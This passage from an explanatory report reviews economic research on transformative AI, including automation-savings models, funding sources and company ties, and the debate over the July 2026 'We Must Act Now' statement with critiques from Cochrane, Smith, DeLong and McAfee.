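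The placements also give little sign that journals prefer modest forecasts. Acemoglu's paper and Jones's paper on growth and extinction each appeared about a year after they were first circulated. Some authors never sought a journal. Restrepo, for example, wrote his chapter for the NBER volume. To detect resistance, researchers would need to know how often the leading journals reject papers on full automation compared with other economic theory of similar quality, and journals do not publish those figures.

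Even an ordinary publication delay can leave an estimate out of date in this field. AI had advanced well beyond the systems behind Acemoglu's estimate by the time his paper appeared. A theoretical model goes out of date more slowly than a forecast, which may be one reason to send theory to journals and publish estimates elsewhere.

Economists outside the group that organised the meetings have begun to build on its models. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, October 2026 draft) starts from a gap in the work of Trammell, Korinek and Restrepo. Automation needs investment, which is partly funded by workers' savings. If machines reduce workers' incomes too quickly, automation could cut off some of its own funding.

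Edhan and Hellman call the point at which this danger ends "breakaway". Suppose continued automation requires 18 units of investment a year, and the owners of machines and AI systems earn 50 units and save 30 percent. They can finance only 15, so workers must supply the other 3. Once the owners earn 60, they save 18 and no longer need workers' savings. Breakaway depends on who receives income as well as on total output, so further automation can bring it closer even if it reduces output slightly.

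### Training and funding

Economists who want to enter the field can start with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at the University of Virginia, where Korinek is faculty director, according to his publisher's biography. They can also read *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for newcomers that covers how to choose a subject, where research is lacking and how a project might influence policy. Trammell and Donghyun Suh, Korinek's co-author, commented on it.

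Much of the money comes from a few foundations and companies. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft support the NBER programme behind the 2025 conference. The measurement conference received money from Sloan, the US National Science Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Eric Schmidt also wrote for the Digitalist Papers, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists him among the signatories of the July 2026 public statement on TAI. His support therefore appears in three places that could look like separate signs of interest.

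AI companies have begun to offer larger sums. Anthropic has pledged $350 million for research and reskilling, according to Windfall Trust, although reskilling could take most of it. The British government has also set up an AI Economics Institute. The institute, chaired by the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, will hire economists, build scenarios and commission outside research.

### Ties to AI companies

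Korinek has the closest tie to a company. He is on leave from the University of Virginia and leads research at Anthropic, which published the scenarios to 2030 that he co-wrote. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which he discloses in the first footnote of his chapter.

The other two organisers of the NBER conference have broader business interests. In disclosures published by NBER, Agrawal reports paid speaking and consulting, shares in technology companies and seats on two company boards, including that of the outsourcing firm Genpact. He also earns a salary as director of a programme for startups. Brynjolfsson reports that industry, government and nonprofits help fund his lab, and that he has given more than 400 talks, some of them paid. Goldfarb, who helps lead the NBER's AI initiative, has disclosed to NBER that he runs a consulting company that advises on AI strategy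 and on legal cases involving large technology companies.

These statements disclose possible conflicts of interest but don't show whether they affected the research. It is also unclear which results an AI company would want. A forecast of very fast growth could help it raise money, while a forecast of mass unemployment could lead to regulation. Restrepo's chapter predicts both growth driven by computing power and a labor share that falls toward zero, so it is hard to say whether it helps or harms Anthropic.

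Company ties may influence which questions economists study and which data they can use. Anyone can check Restrepo's proofs or the equations behind Anthropic's scenarios. But some of the scenarios' inputs come from records of how people use Claude, and outsiders can examine only the records that Anthropic releases. An economist who depends on a company for data may also hesitate to criticise it.

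Access to several companies' records would reduce that dependence. The British institute has agreements with more than thirty firms, including BT and Rolls-Royce, to share data on how they use AI at work. It also planned a working group with Anthropic, OpenAI and other large laboratories. If the laboratories also share usage records, economists could compare one company's figures with another's without working for either.

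## The July 2026 statement and the economists who objected

The workshops and volumes mostly reached economists who were already interested in TAI. Much of the profession took longer to persuade. In an April 2026 New York Times article, *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, Casselman described economists' earlier attitude as scepticism close to dismissiveness. Economists blamed interest rates when unemployment rose among young graduates, and often suspected executives of looking for an excuse when companies said AI had let them cut staff.

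By April, most economists still saw little evidence that AI had disrupted the job market, but more of them thought it soon could, and they worried that policymakers were not ready.

New products seem to have changed more minds than growth models did. Alex Imas was sceptical when ChatGPT came out and changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason step by step. Others changed their minds in early 2026, as AI agents and the programming tool Claude Code spread. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, still thought the discussion focused too much on what AI can do. She pointed out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitised them, and that companies didn't embrace videoconferencing until a pandemic made them.

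### What the statement says and who signed it

On July 13, 2026, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, published "We Must Act Now: A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy". The text is 88 words long and makes three claims:

1. AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Many people could lose their jobs, but living standards could also rise a great deal.
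3. Policymakers, economists and technology leaders must "act now to understand" TAI. They must also create incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people and benefiting society.

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, initially signed the statement, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than half were economists, SiliconANGLE reported in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). Ethier (2026), in *Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn*, counted 40 business school professors but no current dean among the signatories. Within days the total was close to 2,000, according to Axios.

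The signatories disagree about much else. They include Paul Krugman on the left and the free-market economist Tyler Cowen, as well as former policymakers such as Ben Bernanke and Gina Raimondo. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *We are driving in the fog* that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

The wording made such a coalition possible. The first two claims are only about what "may" or "could" happen, so an economist who gave TAI a 5 percent chance of arriving within ten years could sign as honestly as one who gave it 80 percent. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that economists consider the subject respectable, but not of when they expect TAI to arrive.

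### Why Acemoglu and Korinek signed

Acemoglu wrote that he could not have signed the first version and that he helped revise it. The economics blogger Noah Smith quotes his explanation in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026). Acemoglu thinks companies pursuing AGI are in effect trying to displace people from meaningful work. He wants them to build AI that makes workers more useful, and he signed mainly because the statement ends with a call to steer AI in that direction.

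Acemoglu had already taken this position in December 2023, when he and Johnson argued in *Rebalancing AI* that AI must complement workers if it is to bring shared prosperity. They were also sceptical of forecasts of explosive growth. Smith infers that Acemoglu supplied the language about steering. That may be right, but the idea of complementing people could equally have come from an organiser, since Brynjolfsson (2022) had already warned in *The Turing Trap* against focusing too much on AI that imitates people.

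Acemoglu still doubts that AI will bring very fast change. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that recent progress in AI agents had surprised him, but that expecting them to do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years was still unrealistic. He was confident that AI could do 10 percent of tasks or jobs within ten years, and thought the disruption would be huge. That is about twice the 4.6 percent of tasks in his published estimate. If his other assumptions are unchanged, productivity would rise by only about 1.5 percent over the decade, so he can fear serious harm to workers without expecting an economic boom.

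Korinek said in the announcement that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them only a few years. In April he had told Casselman that existing safety nets help people through temporary shocks, and that the shock from AI might be more permanent.

The two economists' reasons could lead to different policies. A government that followed Acemoglu might pay for AI tools that help nurses diagnose patients or electricians find faults. In Korinek and Suh's model of full automation, machines can eventually do everything people do, so such tools would at best help workers temporarily. The lasting problem would be providing an income to people whose labor had lost much of its value, and a government that followed this reasoning might instead prepare a basic income.

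Among the other signatories, Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog and wanted a coordinated effort to understand it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for collective, democratic choices instead of unguided market forces, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Mordecai Kurz of Stanford signed but told Guggenheim that the statement was too weak because it set no principle for governments to follow. His own principle, which resembles Acemoglu's, is that companies can choose how to design AI and should design it to augment workers.

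### Cochrane's case against steering

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution responded to the statement on X with "You must be kidding". He objects to asking policymakers to steer something they do not understand, though he said in a Cato Institute podcast that he hoped AI would be one of the defining technologies of the age.

Cochrane thinks the signatories abandoned their profession's method. Economists usually presume that markets work, and he thinks the statement does nothing to overcome that presumption. In his view, someone who wants to regulate should identify a market failure, show how a regulation would fix it, and consider whether the government might make things worse, and the statement does none of these things.

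Cochrane also points out that regulators did not tell Orville Wright how to set the flaps on his aeroplane, and that people made flying safer as problems appeared. Governments did steer nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and he thinks vague fears deprived a generation of many of the benefits. He expects that if governments had to approve AI models before release, they would use that power to censor the models. He also expects established AI companies to welcome rules that keep out competitors. When the interviewer mentioned government orders for mRNA vaccines, Cochrane agreed that they had worked well, but he considers such successes rare.

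Economists who study TAI have identified market failures, such as AI companies' weak incentive to prevent catastrophes and the lack of reward for gathering information that AI then gives away. But neither problem concerns jobs, the only risk named in the statement. A firm that replaces workers may be producing more at lower cost. If the workers end up poorer, economists' usual remedy is to redistribute some of the gain without changing the technology.

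Cochrane points out that workers displaced by tractors and mechanical looms found other things to do. He adds that the US labor market already has enormous turnover. He recalls, though he is unsure of the figure, that about 2.5 million Americans lose a job each month and slightly more find one.

A rough calculation with his figure shows why speed matters. If AI eliminated 10 percent of about 160 million US jobs over ten years, it would add about 133,000 job losses a month, or 5 percent of normal turnover. The same cut over two years would add about 670,000 a month, or 27 percent. The economy could probably absorb the slower change, unless the losses fell heavily on a few occupations or places. The faster change would be much harder to absorb and would give governments less time to respond. Cochrane's advice to wait and see is therefore more persuasive if change comes more slowly than Korinek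 expects.

The economist David Henderson makes a narrower objection in *This is something*. He accepts the first two claims but thinks "steer" sounds a lot like government control. He was somewhat disappointed that Cowen had signed, and more disappointed that Cowen's colleague Alex Tabarrok had.

### Endorsing policies that nobody has named

Smith declined to sign because he could not tell which policies he would be supporting. He expected that if the organisers later published a second statement with specific proposals, few people would notice who had signed only the first. He wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that he would consider signing if the organisers added specifics.

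He also thinks that steering AI towards helping workers is practically impossible, because inventors cannot predict how businesses will use their inventions. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, but their pay and the demand for them rose. Smith adds that employment rates among young people and adults of prime working age were about the same in mid-2026 as before ChatGPT. The AI that companies are building may already complement workers, in which case a large intervention could leave workers worse off.

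This is a strong argument against having a committee pick which inventions to encourage, but some incentives don't require such predictions. Suppose a firm can do a job with a worker for $100 or a machine for $105. A 10 percent tax on wages raises the cost of the worker to $110, so the firm buys the machine. Taxing both equally would reverse that choice, without anyone needing to know what the next machine will do. It is much less certain whether such a change would affect what AI companies build.

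Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, reposted Smith's essay with comments. He wrote that a deliberately vague manifesto looked like "some kind of marketing funnel" for one faction's agenda, though he was not sure he would have refused to sign such a slender text. He disliked the phrase "act now to understand" because he thinks economists should first think, reach a rough consensus, and only then act.

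DeLong argues that economists have understood the main questions since David Ricardo wrote about machinery in the early 1800s. They need to know how far AI will cut prices, how much more people will then buy, how much labor each unit will require, and whether the loss of existing jobs or of openings for newcomers deserves special concern.

Suppose AI halves both the labor needed to make a product and its price. The table shows how employment in that industry would depend on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price.

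| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | None |
| 2 | +300% | +100% |

British textile production grew so much that jobs in the industry increased, as Cochrane emphasises. But the new jobs were in factories, and the handloom weavers lost their livelihoods. DeLong's main worry is that something similar could happen again much faster.

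The commentary *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* (2026) predicts that politicians will hear only the urgency in the statement. It cites as an example the European Union's data protection law, which was meant to protect consumers but also increased market concentration. Politicians had already proposed a moratorium on data centers and a tax on tokens. The statement gives no guidance on either proposal, so supporters of either one could cite it.

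### McAfee's edited version

Andrew McAfee of MIT has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years and co-founded Workhelix with him, which helps organisations understand how AI is changing them. Brynjolfsson asked him to sign the statement, but McAfee declined and published an edited version of it in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026).

| | Statement | McAfee's version |
|---|---|---|
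| AI in ten years | May be radically more powerful | Is likely to be radically more powerful |
| Economic effects | Could exceed those of the Industrial Revolution, and much faster | Will include major gains in living standards, along with new risks and disruptions that might come quickly |
| What to do now | Understand TAI and build institutions to steer AI | Understand TAI and build the ability to respond quickly |

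McAfee is more confident than the signatories that AI will improve and raise living standards, but he doubts that it will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030. He also objects to mentioning job losses before the benefits, since economists generally believe that technological progress does more good than harm.

He mainly objects to what he calls upstream governance, or building controls before anyone knows the effects. The harm might be small, existing institutions might be able to handle it, or the new rules might be bad ones. As a warning, he recalls the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments and wonders how many of its signatories still think a pause would have been wise.

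The practical difference may be smaller than it looks. Unemployment insurance that expands automatically in a crisis would let a government respond quickly, but officials would have to design it and legislators would have to pass it beforehand. McAfee's version could support that kind of preparation, though not rules about what kind of AI companies may build. One of his readers doubted that a quick response was realistic, since Congress had done nothing about social media's harms to children in more than a decade.

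### Does the AI industry benefit from such letters?

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks the statement helps the AI industry, whatever its authors intended. He says AI companies depend on a widespread sense that they are building the future and that it will arrive very soon, and that a letter every few months helps maintain that impression. He considers the statement's text empty and says its effect comes from pairing an urgent title with the names of Nobel laureates, several of them known sceptics. He also calls it a request for research funding that almost any economist would support.

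The concern is reasonable, since industry executives signed the statement and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when he helped to organise it. Cochrane similarly notes that companies looking for investors benefit from talk of how powerful AI will be. But The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had been softening their warnings about jobs only days earlier, which makes a coordinated campaign less likely. The statement's claims could also be true even if the industry benefits from them.

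### How the organisers have answered

The organisers have answered some of these criticisms, mostly in remarks when they released the statement. Korinek's answer to those who want to wait is that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". According to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*, Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that he wanted economists and policymakers to take AI's disruptive potential more seriously, and that better data was one of his highest priorities. Better data would help both sides, since Cochrane and McAfee also want governments to respond to actual events.

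Measuring AI's effect on work will take more than counting jobs. According to Lichtenberg, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who did not sign the statement, argues that economists have five competing measures of how exposed an occupation is to AI. Two track what workers do with Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. The others use experts' judgments, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The measures differ most for the jobs that seem most at risk, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. A government that promised help to workers in "exposed" occupations would first have to choose a measure.

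At the launch, the organisers did not explain who would steer AI or how. *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), an article from Korinek's university, describes the statement as one contribution to an unsettled debate.

### Three kinds of resistance

Economists who resist the campaign to study and prepare for TAI may doubt that it is near, distrust models of an economy nobody has seen, or oppose making policy before the evidence is available. They often hold only one of these views.

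| | Is TAI near? | Are speculative models useful? | Should governments act early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Doubts the fastest forecasts | Uses a simple model of his own | Yes, to redirect AI |
| McAfee | Expects large changes, but not by 2030 | Wants more research | Only to prepare a quick response |
| DeLong | Thinks 30 years more likely than ten | Prefers questions that go back to Ricardo | Only after thought and rough consensus |
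| Smith | Accepts that AI may become very important | Doubts anyone can predict AI's effects on jobs | Not by steering AI |
| Cochrane | Doubts growth of 10 to 15 percent a year | Doubts their value | Not without a market failure |

Doubts about timing often come from history. DeLong notes that since 1870, waves of technological change have typically taken about 30 years, although he accepts that this one might take ten. Gimbel's hospital records are another example of this delay. At least one critic within the profession thinks the doubts also come partly from habit. For 200 years, economists have told a worried public that machines create better jobs than they destroy, and they have usually been right. They may now treat that experience as a law, although it depended on people remaining better than machines at many things.

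The small number of technical papers on TAI is weak evidence that economists don't take it seriously, though some critics outside economics draw that inference. An economist might think TAI quite possible but see little to publish about it, because there are no data and ordinary concepts of scarcity may not apply. In June 2025, for example, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of possible futures that included extreme abundance and human extinction, but it did not build a research programme around them.

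Cochrane is the clearest critic of speculative models. He says economists are terrible at understanding completely new technologies. He compares research on TAI to estimates of the economic effects of climate change a century ahead, which he considers very poor. He sees no shortage of papers on AI and no market failure that prevents economists from writing more.

His own forecast also depends on a model, though a less explicit one. He predicts that displaced workers will find other jobs because weavers and farmers did, which assumes that AI will leave people with plenty of work they can do better or more cheaply than machines. Korinek and Suh's model shows what happens to wages if that assumption fails. It cannot show whether the assumption will fail, but it helps economists see what the disagreement depends on. The comparison with climate research is a better argument against precise figures,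 such as a growth rate for 2045, than against using a model this way.

The statement works mainly as a reply to economists who thought TAI was too fanciful to discuss. Once 16 Nobel laureates had called for research on it, young economists could study it with less risk to their reputations. Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that there had been "a notable change in the profession", and the signatures are evidence of this. The statement is a much weaker reply to economists who think TAI is decades away, because it contains no evidence about timing and Acemoglu could sign it while still doubting the fastest forecasts.

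The statement also offers little to economists who distrust the models, because it calls for understanding without suggesting how to get it. It probably strengthened resistance to early policy too, because it calls for new institutions before explaining what they would do. Cochrane, Henderson and McAfee all objected most strongly to the final words about steering. If the organisers had only asked economists to understand transformative AI, they might have won over McAfee and Henderson, but they would probably have lost Acemoglu's support.

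### Since August 2026

The organisers do not appear to have published a second statement with specific policies, so Smith's condition for signing remains unmet. They have made more progress on evidence. In August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced the revised "Canaries" study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, and in September Korinek and his colleagues published their scenarios to 2030.

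The British government's AI Economics Institute is one example of the institutions the signatories called for, and its chair, Simon Johnson, signed the statement. The institute can study AI's effects without steering the technology, so even economists who share McAfee's objections could support it.
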